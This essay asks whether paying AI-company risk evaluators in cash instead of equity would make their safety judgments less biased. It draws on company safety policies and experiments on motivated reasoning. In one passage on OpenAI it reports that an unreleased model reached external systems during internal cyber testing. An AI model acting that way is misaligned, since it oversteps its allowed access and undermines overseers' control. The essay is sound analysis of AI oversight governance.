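# Would removing equity from the people who judge AI risk make their judgments less biased?

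## The proposal to pay AI risk judges in cash

Frontier AI companies, the handful of firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They check, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it could sabotage the research it is helping with. Test results only partly determine the decision, so someone has to read them, decide how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place, and tell the company whether to go ahead. A risk judge is anyone whose assessment helps decide whether a model is safe enough to train, use or release.

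The same companies usually pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to acquire shares later. This gives staff an equity upside, meaning that they become wealthier if the shares rise. In 2024 Adam Scholl criticized this arrangement in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that nearly all staff at AI companies receive a substantial part of their pay in equity, including the people who decide whether new models are safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so the people whose job is to warn of danger stand to lose a great deal of money by doing it. Scholl proposed paying them in cash instead.

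Scholl presents this as one of the basics. He suspects that alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) is hard, but thinks companies could fail even if it is easy, by getting simple things like this wrong. He gives no example of an evaluator who slanted a report to protect their shares. His narrower claim, that equity creates a conflict of interest, doesn't need one, because a person can have a conflict of interest without acting on it. The post leaves open whether the conflict makes judgments worse and whether cash would make them better.

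The middle step of the argument also depends on what the risk judge recommends. A verdict that ends a company's main line of work would badly hurt its share price, but most real verdicts are probably closer to a three-week release delay, which might barely move it.

### Who judges risk, and what they own

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July 2026 and sets out how the company judges those risks. Internal subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues look for weak points in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then receive the draft and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development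 and deployment. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power over board appointments, receive the report and the decision afterwards. Both must explicitly approve a report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

The chief executive is Dario Amodei, one of seven co-founders. The policy describes the officer's duties but does not name the officer. AI Productivity, a minor website about AI tools, reported around the time of the October 2024 revision that the post had gone to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer. That report is old, so someone else may hold the post now.

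If it hasn't, both people who sign off on Anthropic's risk reports own very large stakes in the company. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and its prospectus includes a table of shareholdings. Amodei holds 240.6 million shares and Kaplan 242.4 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and each is selling about 3.4 million shares, or 1.4 per cent of his stake, in the offering. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, put each founder's stake at about $14 billion. That figure uses the $58.90 share price from the last private funding round, as Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* explains, and a listing at $2 trillion would roughly double it. At the lower price, news that reduced the share price by one per cent would cost each of them about $140 million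 on paper. This doesn't account for their pledges to give 80 per cent away, which are not legally binding.

The directors' financial interests vary. In May 2026 the board included Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital (Palazzolo, 2026). Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, has only 9,410 shares, worth about $550,000 at the same price, although a charitable fund he set up may buy up to $300 million more in the offering. Much less is public about the experts who draft the reports. Scholl's general description covers them, but ownership tables in a prospectus list only directors, top executives and the largest holders.

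Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes close to being a disinterested judge, one who neither gains nor loses money by the verdict. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company intends the Trust to consist of "financially disinterested trustees" and that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. In April 2026, Anthropic expanded the Trust's role in risk assessment by giving it the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

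An organisation that reviews a Risk Report may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the same rule covers the individuals who do the work and everyone above them in their reporting chain. Close personal relationships with Anthropic staff also disqualify a person. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on companies like itself. The company therefore already accepts something like Scholl's principle for outsiders, but it lets the two people who make the decision own any number of shares. A company might reasonably look to outsiders for independence and insiders for knowledge, rather than expect both from the same person. But an outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can ask for a review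 at other times, but otherwise insiders alone can reach the verdict.

OpenAI divides the work differently. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, gives the central role to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group studies the reports on a model and works out the risk that remains. When OpenAI revised the framework, it explained that the group also advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. According to OpenAI (2025), the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

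OpenAI's directors are also required to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this concession, among others, when the company restructured, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers it the most important. The rule limits the reasons a director may act on, but it can't correct for a preference that the director hasn't noticed. It also doesn't disclose what the members of the advisory group own, and nothing comparable to Anthropic's table seems to be public for them. These arrangements may be about to change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. By August, the company was preparing another version after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI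 Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which has traded on the stock market for decades. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework it left the approval of its response to a dangerous capability to internal corporate councils. Individual holdings on those councils are not public either. Equity there means Alphabet shares, and Alphabet also earns money from search, advertising and cloud computing, so halting one AI model would probably cost a DeepMind employee a smaller fraction of their holding than it would cost someone at a company that sells nothing else. If money is what biases risk judges, the bias should be weaker at DeepMind, other things being equal. (They are not equal, which is a recurring problem with comparisons of this sort.)

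### Incentives for risk staff in the European code

All three companies have accepted, at least on paper, that the incentives of risk staff matter. The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code gives them a way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories of the code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk".

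Signatories to the *Code of Practice* (2025) commit in Measure 8.3 to promote "a healthy risk culture" and to take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for systemic risks approach them in a reasoned and balanced way. One of the measure's seven examples of what indicates such a culture is giving the staff who assess and reduce risks incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and "encourage an unbiased assessment" of the risks. The others include leadership that explains the safety framework to staff, anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who take information to the authorities.

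Measure 8.3 is much weaker than a rule on pay. It lists incentives only as an example of an indicator and does not mention shares or cash, and a signatory could point to surveys and reporting channels instead. Paying every evaluator in stock would not by itself breach the measure.

Measure 8.1 is firmer, but it concerns people's roles, not what they own. A large signatory can satisfy it by giving the job of supporting and monitoring risk management to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. The code does define an "independent external" party as one with no financial dependence on the developer. Like Anthropic's policy, the *Code of Practice* is strict about outsiders' financial interests but vague about those of insiders.

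### Three things that cash pay might be for

People who favour paying risk judges in cash can want quite different results from it, and Scholl's short post doesn't separate them.

Paying AI risk judges in cash instead of equity could have three aims. The first is to stop misreporting, where a judge states a lower risk than he or she believes. For example, an evaluator might privately put the chance of serious misuse at 5 per cent but write 3 because 5 would hold up the release. The second is to correct sincere beliefs distorted by motivated reasoning, where an evaluator reports what she thinks but has weighed the evidence, usually without noticing, to favour the conclusion she would like to be true. The third is to look impartial to outsiders, so that regulators, customers and the public have grounds to rely on the verdict.

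A small calculation keeps the first two apart. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), put probabilities on a scale where separate influences add up. On that scale:

reported risk = risk the evidence supports + shift in belief + shift in reporting

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evidence supports a risk of 10 per cent, but the judge believes it is 5 per cent and reports 3 per cent. The log-odds are −2.20, −2.94 and −3.48, so the shift in belief is −0.75 and the shift in reporting is −0.53 (calculated from unrounded values). If cash pay removed all of the misreporting but left the belief unchanged, the reported figure would rise from 3 to 5 per cent, still half of what the evidence supports.

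Paying judges in cash would probably reduce deliberate misreporting more than it would change sincere beliefs. A judge who misreports because of the share price should be less tempted to do so once she no longer gains from a rise, though some temptation may remain because her salary still comes from an employer who may prefer good news. But someone who has spent five years coming to believe that the company's models are manageable will not change her mind the day her pay changes, even if the hope of getting rich helped form that belief. Cash might do more for a newcomer who has not yet made up her mind, or it might make no difference to her if money never influenced people's judgments.

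Whether cash pay makes outsiders trust the judges more is a separate question from whether it makes the judges more accurate. For outsiders to trust a verdict more, they have to know how the company pays its judges and believe that the judges have no large holdings left from earlier years. One early commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* liked the proposal for a similar reason: it looks easy to carry out, so anyone can draw conclusions from whether a company does it. But if the judges' optimism comes from something other than money, cash-paid judges will keep producing the same low estimates and outsiders will rely on them more. That would be worse than the present situation, in which sceptical readers at least know to discount the estimates. A company could also move its evaluators to cash quietly and get franker reports without gaining any credit for it, and some insiders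 might take a warning less seriously from somebody who loses nothing by giving it.

### Bias, and what would count as a test

Bias here means a consistent gap between a judge's estimate and the one the same evidence would support if the judge had no preference about the answer. Errors that fall evenly on both sides are noise. Preferences aren't always about money, so a judge with no financial stake can still be biased.

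Bias makes little difference when a test gives a clear yes or no, but risk judges at AI companies increasingly work without such tests. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The current threshold leaves at least as much to opinion. For example, a model can cross it if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to the automation of research. Two honest people could easily disagree about whether that has happened or will happen, and what either of them wants to be true could influence their judgment.

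Money is only one possible source of bias, and four others would remain after a switch to cash. People who have put years into a project want it to have been worth doing. Their careers and reputations depend on the field going forward. They take their sense of what is reasonable from the colleagues they talk to every day. And people who already thought the work could be done safely were more likely to apply, get the job and stay.

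All four, like equity, predict that insiders will be more optimistic than outsiders, so we learn almost nothing about pay by finding that they are. A fair test would give the same evidence to judges who differ only in their stake. The evidence has to be the same because insiders normally know more, so their lower estimates may be better informed. The judges have to be alike in other respects because people who accept a job with equity differ from people who turn it down. The cleanest way to make them alike is to assign the stake at random. Even then, a gap between the groups would show only that the stake moves judgments. Judges without a stake might be too pessimistic, so we would need a known outcome to tell which group is nearer the truth. To distinguish misreporting from sincere belief, we would also need something like a private estimate alongside the official one, or a reward for accuracy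 large enough to discourage misreporting.

Nobody can run the full version on catastrophic AI risk. Suppose that insiders put the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent per release and the truth is 1 per cent. The chance of seeing no disaster in a hundred releases is about 90 per cent if the insiders are right and 37 per cent if the true risk is 1 per cent. A clean record would therefore favour the insiders by odds of only about 2.5 to 1, and only a disaster would settle the matter against them. Loan studies and laboratory experiments avoid this problem, because thousands of loans default or are repaid within a few years, and experimenters can assign stakes at random in a laboratory and check the answers the same afternoon.

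## How a financial stake changes a judgment

A risk judge who owns shares can slant an assessment without meaning to. She has to choose what to test, interpret the results, decide when she has seen enough, and remember it all when she writes her report. Motivated reasoning can affect any of these steps, and each step may still look reasonable.

Suppose an evaluator with a financial stake is checking whether a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. She first decides what evidence to look for. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) points to the "myside" bias, in which people easily think of arguments for the outcome they want but need effort to think of arguments for the opposite view. If she hopes for good news, she may therefore think of several tests that the safeguards ought to pass before she thinks of one that might break them.

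Then she has to interpret the results. If the model writes a laboratory protocol with two mistakes, she could reasonably conclude either that it can't do the task or that it nearly can. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a classic study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students from each university counted fewer fouls by their own team than the other university's students did.

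An evaluator's decision about when to stop testing matters more than it seems to. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time. An evaluator who runs it once will wrongly clear a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. But if she accepts a reassuring result and reruns the test only after an alarming one, in case it was a fluke, and goes by the second result, she will clear a dangerous model 36 per cent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), assuming the runs are independent. She ran every test honestly, and double-checking a surprising result is good practice, but double-checking only the alarming results biases her towards clearing the model.

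Memory can add to the effect. People find an argument easier to recall once they have made it, according to the research that Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman review. Someone who told her colleagues in March that the safeguards were adequate will remember her reasons in June, and may have forgotten what worried her.

People are bad at noticing any of this in themselves. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, offer a "moral seduction theory" to explain why professionals often don't know how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If they are right, an evaluator's sincere assurance that her shares make no difference to her is weak evidence. (It isn't evidence that they do make a difference, either.)

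### Why ambiguity matters

Wanting something to be true has little effect on belief when the facts are plain. The economist Guy Mayraz, in *Wishful Thinking* (2013), doubts that anyone believes a coin will land heads because they stand to win money if it does. Wishes can have more effect on beliefs about a new business's prospects or future house prices, because no simple calculation settles these questions and a biased person may never find out that she was biased.

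Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, studied negotiations in which a failure to agree led to a strike that cost both sides. Giving negotiators background information about the dispute made their ideas of a fair outcome more self-serving. A likely reason is that each side had more facts from which to pick those that favored it. Long reports on AI models may likewise make evaluators' judgments more self-serving, though evaluators still need the information.

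Evidence about AI risk is often highly ambiguous in this way. A low score on a dangerous task may mean that the model can't do it, or that the testers haven't yet found the right way to ask. To turn a test score into a probability of real harm, judges must also guess who would misuse the model, how skilled those people are and how long the safeguards would hold. They have no series of past catastrophes to check those guesses against. The bias from equity should therefore be largest in close cases, which is when the company most needs a good judge.

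### A formula for wishful thinking

Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, treats a person's interests as if they were a piece of evidence. His formula is:

p_r(ω) ∝ p(ω) × e^(ψ r(ω))

Here ω is one possible state of the world, such as "this model is dangerous". The unbiased probability p(ω) is the one the person would give that state if she were equally well off in every state. Her payoff in the state, r(ω), is measured in utility, meaning how much the outcome is worth to her, rather than in dollars. The number ψ (psi) is zero for a realist, positive for a wishful thinker and negative for a pessimist, who finds bad outcomes more likely because they are bad. The result, p_r(ω), is the probability she ends up believing. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, one rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

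Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For two states, dangerous and safe:

believed log-odds of danger = unbiased log-odds + ψ × (payoff if dangerous − payoff if safe)

The last term is the "shift in belief" from the earlier calculation of reported risk. An example with invented numbers shows where such a shift could come from. On the evidence alone, a judge would put the chance that a model is dangerous at 10 per cent, which is −2.20 in log-odds. Her shares will be worth $300,000 less if it is dangerous, because customers and regulators will eventually find out. If her utility rises linearly with money and her ψ is 0.25 for every $100,000, the shift is 0.25 × (−3) = −0.75. Her log-odds fall to −2.95, so she believes the chance is about 5 per cent.

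Her error is as large as the change she should make after seeing a test result about 2.1 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one (e^0.75 ≈ 2.1), but there was no such test. Mayraz doesn't suppose that people consciously treat their interests as information about the world, only that they judge as though they did and then act on the result in good faith.

The same shift lowers different estimates by very different amounts. It takes an unbiased estimate of 50 per cent down to 32 per cent, and one of 0.1 per cent down to about 0.05 per cent. Hardly anyone would notice the second change, although it halves the judge's estimate of the risk of something that might be a catastrophe.

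When the unknown is a quantity and not a yes or no, uncertainty enters the formula directly. Suppose that a judge's unbiased beliefs about some quantity x follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that her payoff rises by a for each unit of x. Multiplying the curve by e^(ψax) and completing the square gives another bell curve of the same width, centred on

μ + ψaσ²

The bias is therefore proportional to the stake and to the variance. If the standard deviation doubles because she is more uncertain, her bias becomes four times as large.

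How well the formula fits equity depends on whether the judge has a stake in the facts or in the verdict. Her shares may be worth more if the model is safe, which is a stake in the facts and belongs in r. They may also go up because she approves the release, whether or not she is right, which is a stake in the verdict. In Mayraz's account, people form a belief first and then choose whatever benefits them most given that belief. A stake in the verdict would then give her a reason to misreport her belief, but only a stake in the facts would change it. Real people probably don't separate belief and choice so neatly, because someone who wants to approve a release will usually also want to believe that she is right to approve it.

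*Twisting the truth* (Kovach, 2020) reaches a similar result from a different starting point, which is what a person already has. In the model, people overestimate the chance of outcomes in which that possession pays more. An employee with shares would therefore overestimate the chance of whatever is good for the company. Both theories describe how such a bias would work, but neither can establish how large it is in practice.

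### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz tested his formula on 145 students at Oxford, leaving out anyone who studied economics, finance or business. In half the sessions, the students were "Farmers", who had grown wheat and would sell it at a future price. In the other half, they were "Bakers", who would have to buy wheat at that price. Mayraz put the sessions in random order, so a student's role did not depend on his or her outlook. The students looked at 12 charts of past prices, adapted from real stock prices, and predicted the price on day 100 for each. That price could be anything from £4,000 to £16,000.

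In the standard version, a Farmer received £1 in real money for every £1,000 the final price was above £4,000, and a Baker received £1 for every £1,000 it was below £16,000. Both could earn up to another £1 for an accurate prediction. At the end, the computer picked one chart at random and paid each student only for that chart.

The Farmers predicted an average price of £10,118 and the Bakers £9,728. This £390 gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0016), and it grows to £430 when four students with extreme predictions are excluded. About 63 per cent of Farmers made predictions above the overall median, compared with 38 per cent of Bakers. The stake had a modest effect on beliefs, since the gap was about 3 per cent of the possible range and the two groups' predictions overlapped a great deal.

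The experiment shows that the stake changed people's beliefs rather than leading them to misreport. A Farmer could not raise the price of wheat by predicting a high one, and she lost part of her bonus if she predicted badly. The gap appeared even though a cautious Farmer had a reason to predict too low, since she would then earn the bonus when her wheat sold for little.

Mayraz asked the students afterwards whether anyone can predict prices in financial markets, and those who thought so were more biased than those who didn't. We would expect the opposite if the students had thought the task was hopeless and written down whatever they wanted to be true. Students who were generally more confident in their predictions also seemed more biased, though the evidence for this is weaker. As the formula predicts, the bias was much larger for the charts students were least sure about, with p-values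 between about 0.04 and 0.06 depending on the measure.

The Farmers resemble employees with shares more closely than the participants in most laboratory experiments do. They owned an asset they could not sell before the final day, and were asked for an honest forecast of its price. Every chart stayed in front of them, so they could not have searched selectively or forgotten the bad news. At least part of the bias can therefore arise in the judgment itself, even when a person has all the evidence in view.

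### Knowing one's side before reading the evidence

An older set of experiments gives people a long file to read, which allows the other steps to occur. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) used a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design. Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had the same pages. Each guessed how much a judge had awarded the motorcyclist, and earned a dollar if the guess was within $5,000 of the actual award of $30,560. Then one played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes without agreement cost each of them legal fees.

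The experimenters varied when the participants learned their roles. Some pairs learned which side they were on before they read the file. The others learned only after they had read it and made their guesses, just before the bargaining. All the pairs had the same stakes in the outcome when they bargained, so if a stake affected only what people said to the other side, the timing should have made no difference.

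Pairs who knew their roles before reading failed to settle more often than pairs who learned them afterwards. Autor observes that the timing no longer seemed to matter after allowing for the gap between the two sides' guesses. The most likely explanation is that people with a side to support interpret the file in that side's favour as they read, which is easier than revising a fair estimate later.

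Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. They also found fewer settlements when participants knew their roles before studying the case, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly reliable, but the original estimate of its size was probably too high.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff later gave the same case to 98 business students, who all learned their roles before reading it and whose bargaining results counted towards their course grade. In the ordinary version, guesses of the judge's award were on average $21,783 higher among students playing the motorcyclist than among those playing the driver. When other students had to write down the weaknesses in their own case before guessing, the gap was $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent. The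 students had read about those weaknesses in the file a few minutes earlier, but had apparently given them no weight until they had to write them down.

These guesses mostly seem to reflect a real change in belief. The judge had already ruled, so an inflated guess couldn't increase the award, and an accurate one earned a reward. People also acted on their guesses at their own expense. The two sides' guesses differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't, and the pairs that didn't settle paid the full legal fees. Someone who was only bluffing would normally have given in before running up the full fees.

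An employee at an AI company is nearly always like the pairs who knew their roles before they read, because she owns her shares before she sees the first test result for a new model. If the bias arises while she reads the results, then removing her stake just before she signs the report would be too late for that report, and perhaps for later ones that build on it.

### Auditors and hired agents

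Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, so auditors are a closer parallel to people who judge AI risk than students role-playing lawsuits are. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman recruited 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each read five difficult cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they were working for an outside investor.

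Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the others (p = 0.037). They also valued the companies' positions more favourably, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap in approvals is not enormous, but it came from a single written instruction, with no client to please and no fee at stake. The auditors were also on their guard, because they had signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias" and had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction. This part of the research cannot show whether the auditors misreported their views or believed what they reported, because they gave only one answer each and earned nothing for being right. They may have answered as they thought an auditor in that position would.

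To make that separation, the researchers recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four. Two people in each group negotiated the sale of a fictional company, and each had an agent who advised on its value. The agents first made a report that both negotiators could see. They then gave the experimenter a private valuation, with instructions to be as impartial as they could. An agent earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of eight professors.

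The sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. If the agents had only been exaggerating to please their clients, the two private figures should have been close together, so most of the gap seems to reflect a change in what the agents believed. Part of the gap may not come from motivation, because the agents had seen their client's own valuation before giving theirs, and people tend to stick close to the first number they hear. But the difference between the two sides remained after the researchers adjusted for the clients' valuations.

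The agents knew that their role had affected them, but they underestimated the effect. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their private figure by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these account for roughly $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. An evaluator who sincerely tries to correct for her own shares may likewise leave most of the bias in place.

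The researchers also varied how they paid the agents, and the results cast doubt on the idea that cash pay would fix the problem. Some agents received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the sale price moved in their client's favour, and a third group could hope for future business from the client. The form of pay had no significant effect on the private valuations. Agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing if their client did well, still leaned towards their client's side. In a further experiment every agent received the flat fee, and the gap remained, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million.

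Money may still matter, because the pay experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its 56 agents were spread over six combinations of role and pay, or about nine in each. It also paid a sellers' agent only $2.50 for pushing the price up by $5 million.

The wheat experiment, where money alone did shift beliefs, also differs from this one in how participants were paid, as one would expect from the formula. The Farmers' pay depended on the true price of wheat, while the agents' pay depended on what two people agreed in a negotiation, whatever the company was worth, which is much more like a stake in the verdict. If this distinction holds outside the laboratory, the effect of equity on belief depends on how closely the share price follows the actual safety of the company's models, and not just their release.

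### Larger stakes, and pay for accuracy

A Farmer in Mayraz's experiment could earn at most £12 from her wheat, while each of Anthropic's founders holds about $14 billion in shares. Nobody can run an experiment with stakes that large, so applying the result to the founders depends heavily on how bias grows with the stake.

There is only weak laboratory evidence that larger stakes increase bias. In some of the wheat sessions, Mayraz halved the stakes to 50 pence for every £1,000. With the four extreme students left out, the bias was £257 at the lower stakes and £469 at the higher ones, close to the doubling his formula predicts. But only 26 students played for the lower stakes, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.23).

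Extending the straight line to millions of dollars gives implausible results. If the judge whose $300,000 stake lowered her estimate from 10 to 5 per cent had a $3 million stake instead, and everything else stayed the same, her estimate would fall to about 1 in 16,000. People with $3 million in shares are not generally that certain. So either the effect levels off or the judge cares less about each additional dollar as she grows richer.

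Economists often assume that people care about the percentage change in their wealth. On that assumption, an engineer with $2 million, nearly all in company shares, would feel a 10 per cent fall in the share price about as keenly as a founder with $14 billion, nearly all in the same shares. The founder would lose thousands of times more money, but both would lose about a tenth of what they have. So if the second possibility is right, the junior expert who drafts a risk report could be just as biased as the chief executive who approves it, and a rich person with only a small part of her fortune in the company would be less biased than either. The wheat experiment can't test this, because £12 was a trivial part of anybody's wealth.

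For the worst risks, an evaluator may have more important things at stake than money. If a model could cause a catastrophe, everyone who might suffer from it would like the model to be safe, including an evaluator with a fixed salary and no shares. The formula adds up all the reasons a person has for preferring one state to another, so a wishful thinker would underestimate such a risk even without equity, though equity would add to the bias. Someone whose ψ is negative would overestimate the risk because of the same fear, and such people may be unusually common among those drawn to work on AI safety.

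If a stake in good news distorts judgment, an obvious remedy is to give the judge a stake in being right. Whether that works depends on why people think wishfully. In one group of theories, people enjoy an optimistic belief and accept the errors it causes. The version that Mayraz tests predicts that bias is inversely proportional to the reward for accuracy, so a bonus five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth. In his own theory, the wish affects the judgment before the person considers the consequences of an error, so a larger bonus would not change the bias.

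Mayraz tried maximum bonuses of £1, £2 and £5. With the extreme students left out, the bias was £382, £320 and £575 respectively. He could statistically reject the prediction that the £5 bonus would cut the bias to a fifth of its £1 level (p = 0.014), but the data were compatible with the bonus having no effect. The apparent increase at £5 may be noise, or the larger bonus may have persuaded more students to take the task seriously enough to have an opinion.

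The evidence against accuracy pay is weaker than it looks. Mayraz's scoring rule penalized small errors only lightly. A student whose prediction was £200 too high probably lost a few pence, even in the sessions with a £5 bonus, and so had little reason to look for the mistake. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman rewarded all their agents for accuracy and still found a large bias, but they had no comparison group without the reward, so the reward may have reduced the bias a little. They still doubt that stiffer penalties for dishonest accounting would do much, because a threat of punishment only deters people who know they are doing something wrong. The question has little practical bearing on AI companies, since nobody can score an estimate of catastrophic risk soon enough to pay a bonus on it.

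### From an hour in the laboratory to years at a company

Most of these participants were young and inexperienced, and they were playing for small sums. Autor lists inexperience, low stakes and the chance that participants guess what the experimenter hopes to see as reasons for caution. Professionals might do better because they know the field and have a reputation to protect.

The limited evidence gives little reason to think that experience reduces this bias. Stark and Milyavsky summarise research finding that both lawyers and law students are prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgments when they represent a client. *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes*, a 1995 experiment, found excessive optimism only among people assigned a role in which they had extensive experience. One possible explanation is that experts have more arguments ready for their side than novices do. In the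 accounting experiment, the auditors' years of experience made no difference to their verdicts.

Telling people about the bias doesn't seem to help either. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff describe earlier work in which participants who learned about self-serving bias before bargaining were just as biased as the rest. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune.

The effect of holding a stake for longer is harder to extrapolate. The participants held their stakes for about an hour, whereas an employee at an AI company may hold shares for years. In that time she can accumulate reasons for thinking that the company's models are safe, with each new report building on the last. But she also has time to be proved wrong. If she plays down a model's ability to write malicious code and customers find it doing so a month later, she learns something about her own judgment,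 which no Farmer or Baker had the chance to do. She gets hardly any such correction when she judges the risk of rare disasters.

*Economic Models of Optimism* (Caballero and López-Pérez) reviewed the empirical literature and found abundant and compelling evidence that wishes influence beliefs. How much equity sways a person judging risk is much less certain. The wheat experiment isolated the effect of money and found that tiny stakes had a small effect, while the agents on a flat fee show that a large bias can arise without any financial interest in the answer.

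## What removing equity takes away and what it leaves

The Farmers and Bakers in the wheat experiment kept the same stake until the end. If an AI company replaced equity with cash, most of its risk judges would lose a stake they had held for years. An evaluator who sold her last shares yesterday may judge differently from one who has only ever earned a salary, even though neither has a stake now.

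### Advisers who lost their bonus

Chen and Gesche, in *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, tested what happens when an incentive goes away. Participants advised clients who knew less than they did. The advisers had three risky options, according to the researchers' summary, *Removing commissions does not restore impartial advice*. The experimenters paid some advisers a bonus to recommend a lottery that only people who enjoy risk should choose.

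After the bonus ended, the same advisers had to choose an option for themselves and advise a second client, with no money depending on what they recommended. They chose the lottery for themselves, and recommended it again, up to six times more often than a control group of advisers who had never been offered a bonus.

That figure is a ratio, and it is the top of a range. Few people should want such a lottery, so the control group probably chose it rarely. If 5 per cent of them did, for example, a sixfold difference would mean that 30 per cent of the advisers who had lost a bonus chose it and most still did not.

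Chen and Gesche explain the result by a wish to appear incorruptible. An adviser who stops recommending the lottery once the bonus ends has more or less admitted that she recommended it for the bonus. If she keeps recommending it, and even picks it for herself, she can go on thinking that her first recommendation was sincere. Her own choice was more than talk, because she had to live with a gamble that wouldn't suit most people. But choosing a lottery is partly a matter of taste, so her choice doesn't show that she misjudged the odds.

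Suppose an evaluator cleared four models while she owned shares in her company. The company then buys the shares back and pays her in cash, and a fifth model produces much the same test results as the fourth. If she calls those results alarming, people will ask why she didn't say so last time and whether the shares had influenced her. She can avoid these questions by clearing the fifth model too. The company would then see no change in her verdicts and might wrongly conclude that the shares had never mattered.

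That is another reason to expect cash pay to reduce bias more among newcomers, who have no earlier judgments to defend. Chen and Gesche similarly suggested that commissions might continue to bias financial advice in the United Kingdom even after regulators banned commission-based advice.

The experiment probably overstates the problem in one respect. Each new AI model brings new evidence, which gives an evaluator a legitimate reason to change her mind, and the advisers had no such reason. The experiment also used a one-off bonus and a second client soon afterwards, so it didn't test whether the effect fades over a year or whether owning shares for five years would make it stronger.

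### The stakes that remain

Even someone who could ignore her past verdicts would usually still have a financial interest in the company's success after the switch to cash pay.

The most obvious stake that remains is the shares an evaluator already owns. Say she has $2 million in vested shares, which she keeps even if she leaves, and would have received another $300,000 in equity this year. Paying her in cash instead cuts her stake from $2.3 million to $2 million, or 13 per cent. If bias grows in proportion to the stake, as it does in the Mayraz formula, 87 per cent of her bias remains. A newcomer with no shares would have no equity stake at all. The form of future pay makes almost no difference to the stake of Dario Amodei, whose shares were worth nearly $20 billion at November's listing price of $83.

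Shares in a former employer have more complicated effects. People who move between the few frontier AI companies may keep their old shares. An evaluator at Anthropic who still owns part of OpenAI stands to gain from a flaw that only Anthropic's models have, because customers may switch, but to lose from a danger that all frontier models share, because regulators may restrict every company. Her old shares would therefore give her a reason to be harsh about Anthropic's own mistakes and relaxed about the dangers common to the industry, which probably include the worst ones.

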